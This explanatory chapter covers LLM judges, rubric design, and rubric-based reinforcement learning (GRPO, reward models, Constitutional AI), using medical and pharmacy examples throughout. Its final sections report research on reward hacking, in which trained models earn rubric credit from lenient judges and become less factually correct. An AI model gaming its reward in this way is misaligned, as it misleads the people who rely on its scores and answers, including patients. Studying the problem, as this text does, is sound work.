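Simple accuracy has the same weakness as simple agreement between two experts. If 4 of 100 replies suggest changing the warfarin dose, a judge that always answers "no" is right 96% of the time but misses all 4.

Researchers therefore often use macro-F1. The F1 score for "yes" combines the share of the judge's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The judge that always answers "no" gets 0.98 for "no" and 0 for "yes", so its macro-F1 is only 0.49.

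To choose a judge for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three models grade replies to 101 tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.59. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 each averaged about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54. The two OpenAI models had a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.81 for the experts, both higher than HealthBench's. By these measures, replacing one expert with o4-mini would make little difference to how often graders agree, though it could change which mistakes they make.

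A macro-F1 near 0.80 looks less impressive on ProfBench, where the specialists agreed with each other almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.91 on 1,127 judgments). The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a macro-F1 of 0.79 and clearly matched the specialists less well than another expert did. A team needs to know how well its own experts agree before it can tell whether a judge is good enough.

These errors matter less for a model's average score than for a single reply. When Wang and colleagues used their chosen judge to score three models, its scores were within 1.3 percentage points of the experts', because many of its mistakes in opposite directions cancelled out. The mistakes can do more harm in training, which rewards individual replies.

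Mistakes don't cancel out if a judge favours a particular model. GPT-4.1 nano marked OpenAI's o3 14.5 points lower than the experts did, but Grok 4 only 0.7 points lower, which would distort any comparison between the two. The best judges kept such differences to about a point or less. Letting a judge reason for longer usually brought it closer to the experts, but also tended to raise the scores it gave o3. Price was a poor guide to quality. An open model from OpenAI, with its reasoning effort adjusted to the type of criterion, matched Gemini 2.5 Pro on a measure combining accuracy and fairness, and cost $0.70 to run, compared with $41.46 for Gemini.

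A good rubric also makes the judge more reliable. In tests of the rubric-writing tool *iRULER*, the judge's agreement score was 0.88 with a rubric and 0.76 without one. Specific criteria seem to help most. Dhole asked judges to distinguish physicians' replies from replies that a model had written to fit criteria for unrelated questions. The judges did better with criteria written for the question than with five general ones, such as accuracy and completeness. Both replies often met the general criteria, which produced ties.

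A short program can check some criteria, such as length and format, without relying on the judge model's opinion. Models are unreliable at counting words, so Liu and Wang let their judge write and run such programs.

For the warfarin rubric, the pharmacist could grade perhaps 50 replies herself and compare her answers with the judge's, one criterion at a time. She should include several replies with the bad advice about the dose, even if she has to write them, because a random sample might contain none.

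### Comparing finished work instead

A rubric can only reward or penalize what its writers thought of. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, professionals in the relevant field instead compare an AI system's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. The tasks cover 44 occupations and come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In October 2025, the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality.

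A grader who compares whole pieces of work can react to a fault that nobody listed. A pharmacist shown replies B and C would notice the advice about the dose at once, even if no rubric mentioned it. However, her choice does not show what to fix, and the result depends on how good the human expert's version was.

Replacing these professionals with a model judge saves time, but the judge's grades again need checking. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gave a small Gemini model the rubric for each GDPval task and had it compare the AI's work with an expert's without knowing which was which. Its judgments of whether the AI's work was at least as good matched those of human experts in 23 of 32 cases (72%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 84%.

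### When a model writes the rubric

Rubrics take experts a long time to write, so having a model write them is appealing. Dhole tested this by asking Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to write rubrics for questions that already had rubrics by physicians. On average, it missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched none of theirs. When it was first given physicians' rubrics for similar questions, both figures fell to about 42%, though its rubrics became more repetitive. These percentages depend heavily on how similar two criteria must be to count as a match, but the examples also raised the rank correlation between scores based on the model's rubrics and scores based on the physicians' from 0.43 to 0.55.

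One of the questions came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' criteria included working with the staff to arrange transport and knowing what to do about heavy bleeding in the meantime. The model's criteria were vaguer, and half of them had the minus-sign mistake described above. For example, the model gave −4 points to "Does not downplay the urgency of complications". A judge that applied the model's ten criteria literally would give a perfect reply 17 points and then take away 17. Such mistakes may help explain why the physicians' replies averaged −0.04 with the model's rubrics and 0.37 with the physicians' own.

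The physicians' rubric for this question also has a flaw. It gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a prolonged labour, but takes away 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. Testing the rubric on a few real replies would probably have exposed the conflict.

Stronger models write better rubrics, but people still tend to make them stricter. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics by three models with human-revised versions for 200 tasks about whether AI agents use tools safely. The revisions mostly tightened criteria that were too lenient or too vague. GPT-5.1 came closest to the revised versions. Its scores differed from theirs by 0.115, about as much as they differed between its own repeated attempts (0.120). The human changes were therefore small, but they tended to make the rubrics stricter, which matters for safety. People who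 revise a draft may also overlook what it left out.

Ding's results look more favourable to machine-written rubrics. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each type of web task, then used them to score an agent's work. Its scores correlated at 0.79 with human rankings, compared with 0.51 for a fixed, general rubric and 0.65 for a template designed for the field. Some of the gain came from other parts of the method, such as the minimum scores. The experiment also didn't include expert-written rubrics for the particular tasks, so it shows that specific criteria help, but not that a model writes them better than an expert.

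A model can be trained to write rubrics, but the result depends on what the training rewards. Liu and Wang rewarded their model when its rubric led the judge to choose the reply that people had preferred. With training, the judge got better at picking the preferred reply, but the model's rubrics agreed less with experts' rubrics. This makes sense because people's choices can reflect length as well as substance, so "Gives a detailed explanation" may predict the preferred reply as well as "Advises against taking ibuprofen" does. If both replies advised against ibuprofen, the ibuprofen criterion would not help the judge choose between them, although it is the most important one on the pharmacist's list.

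For now, it makes sense for the pharmacist to write a few rubrics herself, have a model draft more from these examples, and then correct the drafts, paying particular attention to missing criteria and to penalties.

### Learning criteria from experts' writing

Experts also reveal their standards in their finished work. Li and colleagues at Meta used such work to build rubrics without asking any expert to write or grade anything. They took well-written research papers, removed one section from each, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A good judge should usually prefer the original.

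At first, the judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of direct comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Rubrics made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote the instructions for generating a rubric for each section, the model's version scored higher every time.

The rubrics were mostly checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A section that crammed in the whole paper's contents scored well, while the original lost points for details its author had deliberately left out. The same bias toward coverage may partly explain why physicians' replies score so poorly on HealthBench.

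Li and colleagues then used another model, Kimi K2.6, to revise the instructions for generating rubrics. In each of seven rounds, they showed it where the originals had lost to the model-written versions and had it suggest changes that would raise the originals' scores relative to those versions. They told it to look for real differences in quality, not superficial signs of AI writing. They used eight papers for the revisions and tested the results on five others. On average, the originals in the test set went from scoring 4.2 points below the model-written versions to 2.76 points above them, mostly because the average for the model-written versions fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new criteria gave credit for selecting material well, being economical, and keeping to the section's purpose.

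The positive gap alone is not strong evidence, because the search was designed to produce one. It is more convincing that the originals led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points for the best-written papers but by only 0.37 for the worst. The judge also has to be good enough to apply the criteria. The small model Qwen3.5-27B still preferred machine writing to the human originals when given similar rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles.

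The researchers also used the rubrics as the reward for training Qwen3.5-27B to write sections, with 2,244 examples from 561 papers and a larger model as the judge. Training on one set of rubrics raised the score on that set from 8.1 to 11.0, on a scale where the human original gets 10. But it lowered the score on a second set, which targeted the faults that remained, from 10.4 to 7.0. They then trained on both sets and made a third for testing only. With GPT-5.6 as the judge, the lowest of the model's scores on the three sets rose from 8.1 to 9.6, compared with 9.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The two models tied on the third set. The same method worked well for continuing stories (2.8 to 8.2) but much less well for Wikipedia articles (2.7 to 4.0).

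Only 38 human judgments support these results, and the researchers made all of them. In 18 blind comparisons of sections from their own papers, they preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's 16 times. For stories, they preferred it 19 times out of 20. These margins are too large to be luck, so the training very probably improved the writing. But the researchers compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so the evidence that it writes nearly as well as the experts comes entirely from AI judges.

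## Training on expert feedback with reinforcement learning

A judge that scores replies against the pharmacist's rubric can also provide the reward for reinforcement learning. Meta's researchers used a judge this way to train a model to write paper sections and stories. Developers also commonly turn her judgment into a reward by fitting a reward model to her choices between replies, or by having an AI system apply written principles. The training is much the same with all three kinds of reward.

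### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward model takes a question and a reply and outputs a single score. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers usually build one from a pre-trained language model by replacing the last layer, which produces next-word probabilities, with one that produces the score. Reward models range from 350 million to 70 billion weights, and larger ones generally handle unfamiliar replies better.

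The pharmacist only makes choices, so developers need a rule that connects her choices to scores. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of reply A. If two replies have equal scores, the model gives each a 50% chance of being her choice. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make her choices as probable as possible, by reducing −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) across all the pairs. Pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly change its weights most, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly change them.

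The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave them all the same, so a high score doesn't mean that a reply is safe to send.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that giving each reply a single score also forces the replies into one consistent order. A panel's preferences don't always have such an order. Among three pharmacists, two might prefer reply A to B, a different two B to C, and another two C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that people make these choices under time pressure and with ambiguous instructions, and may reward a confident reply even when it is wrong. A reward model trained on their choices will learn to do the same.

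Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the same kind of pairs, without a reward model, to favour the preferred replies over the rejected ones.

### Written principles applied by an AI

Comparisons take up a lot of people's time. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced human judgments of harmfulness with an AI's judgments, guided by a list of written principles. The procedure, as *Institutional AI* (2026) describes it, starts with a model that people's feedback has trained only to be helpful:

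1. The model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies.
2. It criticizes each of its replies using the principles, then rewrites the reply.
3. Developers fine-tune a pre-trained model on the rewritten replies.
4. The fine-tuned model writes two replies to each new prompt.
5. A feedback model receives both replies as a multiple-choice question, along with a principle picked at random. Its probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" become the preference label. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the label is 75% for A.
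6. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as it would with human comparisons.

The pharmacist could write a principle such as "Choose the reply that is less likely to lead a patient to combine medicines dangerously." This takes her a minute and applies to every medicine, but the feedback model has to be able to identify dangerous combinations. Her warfarin rubric doesn't have this problem because the criterion includes the relevant fact.

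*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) cites early studies in which AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback on benchmarks, or better, and cost much less. It also notes that designers who choose fairly specific principles build some of their own preferences into them. To address this, Collective Constitutional AI has an outside group, for example one selected to be representative, choose the principles. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model infers principles from people's past judgments. A hospital could use the inverse method to draft principles from its pharmacists' verdicts, and then have a pharmacist check the drafts.

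Later methods apply written criteria more directly. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, mention a 2024 method, Rule Based Rewards, that used natural-language rules themselves as rewards for safe behaviour. They treat constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object. Both set out what matters, but a constitution does so before anyone asks a question, while a rubric does so for a particular question.

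### How GRPO turns scores into training

Many recent projects that train on rubric scores use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For the warfarin question, it would work like this:

1. The policy writes several replies to the same question.
2. The judge scores each reply against the rubric.
3. A program works out how far each score is above or below the group's average. The result is the reply's advantage.
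4. Training makes the words of replies with positive advantages more probable and the words of replies with negative advantages less probable.
5. The updated policy writes new replies to other questions, and the process repeats.

The advantage of reply i is:

advantage = (reward of reply i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The four warfarin replies scored earlier have normalized scores of 0.85, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.5625 and a standard deviation of about 0.246. Reply A's advantage is therefore (0.85 − 0.5625) / 0.246 ≈ 1.17.

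| Reply | Score | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|
| A: advises against ibuprofen and names the bleeding risk | 0.85 | 1.17 |
| B: only refers the patient to a clinician | 0.40 | −0.66 |
| C: does all of this, but suggests changing the warfarin dose alone | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| D: does none of these things | 0.25 | −1.27 |

Training on this group would make C more likely, although it gives dangerous advice, and would make the safe but unhelpful B less likely. GRPO also gives every word of a reply the same advantage, so it reinforces the sentence in C about changing the dose as much as the warning about bleeding.

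A long training run might correct this. A reply with all of C's good advice and none of the bad would score 1.00 and beat C whenever both appeared in the same group. But training can reinforce such replies only after the policy writes them, and until then the policy learns to give the dangerous advice more often.

GRPO compares answers only with others in the same group, whereas older methods usually train an additional model to predict how much reward to expect. Differences within the group are therefore the only thing that gives the training a direction, as Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, discussed in detail below.

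Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in scores into a large advantage. If four replies score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last gets an advantage of about 1.73, more than A got for being much better than D. One mistake by the judge on a minor criterion could produce a gap like that. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division.

### The penalty for drifting

Two other parts of GRPO keep the policy from changing too much. The training raises this quantity:

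average of min(ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The formula averages over the words in each reply and then over the replies in the group. For each word, ρ is the policy's current probability of choosing it divided by the probability when the policy wrote the reply. The clip function keeps ρ within a narrow range so that a single batch of replies can't change the policy much. Bansal and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. Once a word in a good reply has become 1.28 times as probable, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective.

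The last term penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model over the whole run. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently two models assign probabilities to the same text. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the starting model's, averaged over text the policy writes. If the policy now chooses a word 80% of the time where the starting model chose it 20% of the time, that word contributes ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39. With β set to 0.1, as in the Vanguard study, this lowers the objective by about 0.14.

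Without such a penalty, a policy might learn to produce odd text that the judge scores highly. A large β makes this less likely, but also makes it harder for the policy to learn anything new. The penalty doesn't discourage reply C if the starting model already gives that advice, because repeating it doesn't move the policy away from that model.

### A larger penalty or a veto

The pharmacist can lower C's advantage by increasing the penalty for suggesting a change of dose. With a penalty of 5, C scores well above the group's average. With a penalty of 10, its score of 0.60 equals the average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. With a penalty of 20, C has the lowest score of the four.

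She could also use a veto, which sets the reward to zero if a reply breaks a rule she considers absolute. *CARE* (2026) gives the formula:

reward = rubric score × s₁ × s₂ × …

Each s is 1 if the reply follows a particular rule and 0 if it breaks it, so breaking a single rule makes the whole score 0.

| Reply | Advantage, penalty of 5 | Advantage, penalty of 10 | Advantage, penalty of 20 or a veto |
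|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1.17 | 1.59 | 1.54 |
| B | −0.66 | −0.45 | 0.08 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.00 | −1.21 |
| D | −1.27 | −1.13 | −0.40 |

The veto and the penalty of 20 give the same advantages here. The veto removes the 15 points C earned for its good advice, while the larger penalty gives the other three replies 15 more points for avoiding the fault. Both lower C by 15 points relative to the other replies, and GRPO computes advantages only from differences between rewards.

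A penalty of 10 is not always enough, because a reply's advantage depends on the other replies in its group. In a group of C and three copies of D, C would score above average again. To make sure that C never scores higher than a reply without the fault, the penalty has to be larger than the sum of the positive weights, which is 15 here.

A very large penalty would cause a different problem. If C received a reward of −10, the advantages of A, B and D would be 0.65, 0.55 and 0.52, so training would reinforce a useless answer almost as much as a good one.

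*HealthCraft* (2026), a simulated emergency department for training and testing AI agents, uses a veto that sets the reward to zero if the agent fails any safety-critical criterion. Models routinely met 10 of a task's 11 criteria and still scored zero. Many of the safety criteria concern whether the agent placed a particular order, which a program can check in a log. The pharmacist's veto would rely on a judge reading prose, so one misreading could reduce a good reply's reward to zero. She should test the judge more thoroughly on the veto criterion than on the others.

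*ClinTutor-R1* (2025), an AI tutor for medical students, was trained with a large negative reward for replies that fail to correct dangerous reasoning. Its developers added this penalty after seeing the model soften or skip such corrections to stay pleasant.

This weakness of weighted sums has already appeared in practice. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), medical models trained on a weighted sum met more of the rubric's criteria, but their answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' criteria that were not used in training.

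### Testing rubrics as rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of rubric scores as rewards for medical and scientific questions. The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 questions in each field. A stronger model, rather than experts, wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer. Qwen then wrote 16 replies to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them.

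The researchers calculated the reward in two ways. In one, the judge checked each criterion and a program added up the weights. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the reply a single rating from 1 to 10. They compared both with three simpler rewards from the same judge, which rated replies with no guidance, rated them against the reference answer, or applied one generic list of criteria to every question.

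The single rating with a rubric worked best. It beat the unguided rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but in one way more convincing, because multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong. GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement there may come from learning to produce answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly. The generic list did worse than criteria written for each question.

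In a smaller experiment, they trained the model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, which let them compare model-written rubrics with physician-written ones.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Unguided rating as reward | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
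| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer seems to have mattered about as much as the rubric. Each alone raised the score by about 8 points over an unguided rating, and together they raised it by 12. Physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote when it had a good answer to work from. So an expert without time to write criteria might still contribute a lot by writing or approving one answer per question.

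OpenAI's summarization project left open whether training on judgments beats copying an expert's writing. In this experiment it did, by more than 14 points. But physicians' own replies tend to score poorly on HealthBench, so a model that learned to write like a physician probably would too.

In a related test, the trained model scored 37.2% whether or not its rubrics included penalties, and slightly higher (38.8%) when the criteria had no importance labels. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the model-written penalties were too vague to be useful, because predicting the worst mistakes takes expertise. They may be right, but an average over 1,000 conversations could also easily miss a change in rare but dangerous advice, which the pharmacist's penalty is meant to prevent.

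### What later comparisons found

Later projects have mostly confirmed that small models improve a lot when trained on rubrics. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians selected, corrected and added to criteria drafted by GPT-5.1, producing 7,034 checked examples. Training on these raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the hardest part of HealthBench from 5.2% to 22.9%, above GPT-5.1 Instant's 20.8%. Because checking every example was expensive, *ClinAlign* also collected recurring criteria into a library to reuse for similar questions.

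*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model with GRPO, using a more finely graded reward than a sum of yes-or-no answers. The model's accuracy on HealthBench's heart-related questions rose from 0.362 to 0.502, nearly matching the 0.508 of OpenAI's open 120-billion-weight model.

Gains can be much smaller. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model on criteria curated by experts and raised its score from 0.756 to 0.795. They measured this on the same cases they had used to choose the best version of the model, so the real gain is probably even smaller.

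Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, had a model turn ordinary documents into questions, answers and weighted rubrics. Across seven benchmarks, reinforcement learning with these rubrics beat three other ways of training on the same material: further pre-training, fine-tuning on labelled examples, and reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards. The gains were largest in healthcare and instruction following. This suggests that a team could get more from a pharmacy textbook by using it to write rubrics than by training the model directly on the text.

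Criteria can also come from a model's mistakes. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues, 2026), a language model examined incorrect solutions to technical problems and listed about 250 typical errors for each field. A judge then marked a new solution as wrong if any of the errors applied to it. Models trained with this judge were up to 45% more accurate than those trained with an ordinary judge. They came close to the accuracy of models trained on known answers, with as little as a fifth of those answers. The pharmacist's notes on rejected replies could be used in the same way, although her field has fewer answers that a program can check.

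An expert's judgment is sometimes just a label, such as whether a document is worth an investor's time. *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on expert labels to filter financial information for the investment firm Bridgewater. The model outperformed the leading general models at a fraction of their cost, so specialized training can still be worthwhile for narrow tasks that a company repeats constantly. The model also learned from stronger models, so its performance is not due to the labels alone.

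### Vanguard's query rewriter

Bansal and colleagues at Vanguard collected expert judgments and used them to train a model, with the aim of improving searches of large document collections. A customer might type "can I move my old work pension without paying tax", while the relevant document uses terms such as "rollover" and "tax-deferred". A small language model can rewrite the question before the search. They wanted experts to judge the rewrites because good rewriting depends partly on knowing regulations and a company's own terminology.

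They used a four-step method:

1. **Grading.** Experts looked at about 100 pairs of questions and rewrites, chosen to include both successful and unsuccessful searches and some questions that the model had copied unchanged. They graded each search result 0, 1 or 2 and explained the grade.
2. **Writing the rubric.** The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. A judge model gives each criterion 0, 1 or 2 points.
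3. **Validation.** Before training, they checked that the judge's scores separated good rewrites from bad ones and ranked them as the experts did.
4. **Training.** They used the judge's scores as part of the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, with GRPO.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---:|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 |
| Keeps important names, dates and terms | 0.25 |
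| Adds specific terms that help to find the answer | 0.25 |
| Is a single, clean search query | 0.15 |

A rewrite that gets 1 out of 2 for names and full marks on everything else scores 0.35 + 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.875. The final reward combines this rubric score with a retrieval score, which depends on how many of the top passages contain the answer and how high they rank. The rubric score made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the final reward, depending on the run.

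### Why all-or-nothing rewards stall learning

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If the retrieval part of the reward were simply 1 when the search finds the answer and 0 when it doesn't, all eight rewrites of a question would get the same score whenever they all succeeded or all failed, and their advantages would be 0.

If each rewrite succeeds with probability p, and a group contains G rewrites, the chance that a group gives no signal is:

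p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a difficult question with p = 0.1 and G = 8, this is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. The policy therefore learns nothing from about 43% of its groups, nearly always because all eight rewrites failed. At p = 0.5 the figure is under 1%. Doubling the group to 16 rewrites would reduce the 43% to about 19%, but the policy would have to generate twice as much text.

A graded reward avoids most of these ties. Suppose eight rewrites all fail to bring the right document into the top three, but one brings it up to seventh place and another keeps a name that the rest dropped. An expert would see that these two are better, and a graded reward can score them higher.

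The formula assumes that rewrites are independent, but a model's rewrites of the same question are often very similar and succeed or fail together. When Bansal and colleagues tested their rewards on the untrained model, scores differed within only 6.5% of groups under the all-or-nothing reward. This rose to 41.4% under the graded retrieval reward and to about 44% when the rubric was added. In a separate measurement, every rewrite failed in 18% of groups, so many of the other tied groups were probably questions the model already handled well, where the lack of a signal does less harm.

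Other researchers have tried to recover a signal from groups of replies with tied scores by comparing the replies with each other. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), which trains medical models, this mostly helped with general tasks, while scoring each criterion on three levels helped more with medical tasks.

### What the expert rubric added

The researchers tested the trained rewriters on about 9,000 questions. The main measure was top-3 recall, the share of questions for which the answer appeared in the first three search results.

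| Method | Top-3 recall | Groups with a signal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original question, no rewriting | 71.91% | – |
| Rewriting by a prompted model, no training | 67.90% | – |
| Trained with an all-or-nothing reward | 67.96% | 6.5% |
| Trained with a graded retrieval reward | 71.94% | 41.4% |
| Trained with graded retrieval plus the expert rubric | 74.00% | 44.6% |

Training with the all-or-nothing reward left recall about where prompting had, roughly 4 points below using the original question. The graded retrieval reward only brought recall back to the level of the original question. Adding the rubric raised it by about 2 more points, even though it hardly increased the number of groups with a signal. This gain therefore came mainly from what the criteria rewarded, not from having more differences to learn from.

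The paper reports a gain of up to 6 points over all-or-nothing training. The gain over searching for the user's own words is smaller, at 2.09 points, or about 190 more questions out of 9,000. In the top ten results, it falls to 0.6 points.

The rubric's effect is small but probably real. All three weights for the rubric gave top-3 recall between 73.6% and 74.0%. Two other AI judges, which had no part in the training and didn't see the rubric, also gave slightly higher marks to answers based on the new searches. The rubric also made the rewriter less specialized. When the rewriter was trained for top-10 results but tested on the top 3, recall fell to 68.98% with the retrieval reward alone, lower than with the original question, but stayed above 73.5% with the rubric.

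The comparison with all-or-nothing training isn't quite fair, because the researchers replaced groups without a signal in the graded runs but not in the all-or-nothing run. This doesn't affect the comparison between the graded runs with and without the rubric, which matters most for judging the experts' contribution.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment didn't involve financial documents. The questions came from Natural Questions, a public collection of general-knowledge questions. The criteria were also general enough that a careful person with no knowledge of finance could have written them. Nobody trained a rewriter on a rubric written by such a person or by a model, so the study can't show how much the experts' knowledge contributed.

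The retrieval reward also required knowing the right answers, because it checked whether passages contained them. A company with thousands of unanswered customer questions would need another way to calculate it. Bansal and colleagues describe checking their judge against the experts but don't report how often the two agreed. The pharmacist could copy their four steps, but she should publish the agreement rate and include a rubric written without her help as a comparison.

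### What AI companies disclose about their training

AI companies say much more about the experts they employ than about how they use those experts' judgments in training. PYMNTS reports that professionals from Mercor and similar platforms both teach and grade models. However, grading can be used for either training or testing.

According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example replies. They describe ideal behaviour and identify mistakes, and their feedback becomes rubrics that researchers use to measure new models. OpenAI says this work helps improve ChatGPT's answers, but it doesn't say whether the rubrics are used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

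OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to health questions with unlimited time and internet access but without AI. A separate panel compared these with models' replies and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, higher than the physicians'. However, GPT-5.5 Instant differs from earlier models in many ways, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that isolates the effect of training on physicians' feedback.

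Anthropic is similarly brief about its methods. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, states that training after pre-training aimed to match the model's behaviour to the values in Claude's constitution. Paid workers helped by choosing between outputs, evaluating safety and trying to provoke bad behaviour. This sounds like a combination of comparisons and written principles, but the card's description of training doesn't name an algorithm or explain how the workers' choices became rewards.

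Rubric rewards may well be common in commercial training, given how much companies pay professionals to write criteria. But the public evidence that these rewards work still comes mainly from research on much smaller models, most with 1.7 to 27 billion weights.

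## When training raises the score but not the quality

Suppose the pharmacist's team trains a model on her warfarin rubric, and its average score climbs from 0.50 to 0.90. The model may now give better advice, or it may have learned to write replies that score well without being better. Researchers call the second outcome reward hacking. It requires no intention to cheat, because training strengthens any behavior that scores well, even when the score is wrong.

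One cause is a judge that gives credit for a criterion the reply doesn't meet. For example, if a reply says only that "mixing medicines carries risks", the judge might count that as a warning about bleeding.

The other cause is a rubric that leaves out something important, even when the judge applies it correctly. A reply could meet all of the pharmacist's criteria and then tell the patient to take as much paracetamol as they like instead. An overdose can destroy the liver, and regular use can strengthen the effect of warfarin. But the rubric doesn't mention paracetamol, so the reply would score 1.00. A better judge would catch the vague warning but still give this reply full marks.

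### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the two causes separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. A language model generated a rubric for each question.

They trained the model twice on each subject, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o mini, which is cheap to run, and the strong one was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades had no effect on the training.

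Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run, the weak judge was giving almost two thirds of its new credit for criteria that the panel thought the answers didn't meet. Chance errors could explain some of the rise in this share, because they make up more of the new credit once a model stops improving. But chance errors alone would not explain why the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off.

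HealthBench, with its physician-written criteria, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Training a larger model didn't prevent the problem. With the weak judge, the share of rejected credit rose by about 25 points for models with 14 and 32 billion weights too.

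### Three mistakes that judges repeat

The researchers collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit and the whole panel disagreed. They had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each case and a smaller model sort the descriptions. Three kinds of mistake were about equally common.

| Mistake | Share | How it might look in a pharmacy |
|---|---:|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the bleeding risk and its warning signs, but the reply gives only the risk. |
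| Crediting something unstated | 34.6% | The reply says to avoid ibuprofen, and the judge assumes that it has explained why. |
| Matching the topic but not the claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a higher risk of bleeding, but the reply mentions an upset stomach. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both. Most mistakes of the first kind involved a criterion that combined two requirements, so PRBench's rule that each criterion should check one thing would prevent many of them.

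The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on 200 other questions. The panel members had a macro-F1 of 79.4% to 81.3%. The weak judge scored 76.3% in medicine and 74.5% in science, while the strong judge scored about 80% in both, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. The panel may therefore have rejected some deserved credit in the strong judge's runs, although requiring all three members to agree makes this less likely. The difference between the weak and strong judges is better established than the exact percentages.

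### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

To look for faults in the rubrics themselves, the researchers had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against answers from the original model, once with the rubrics and once without. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

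In the comparison without rubrics, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
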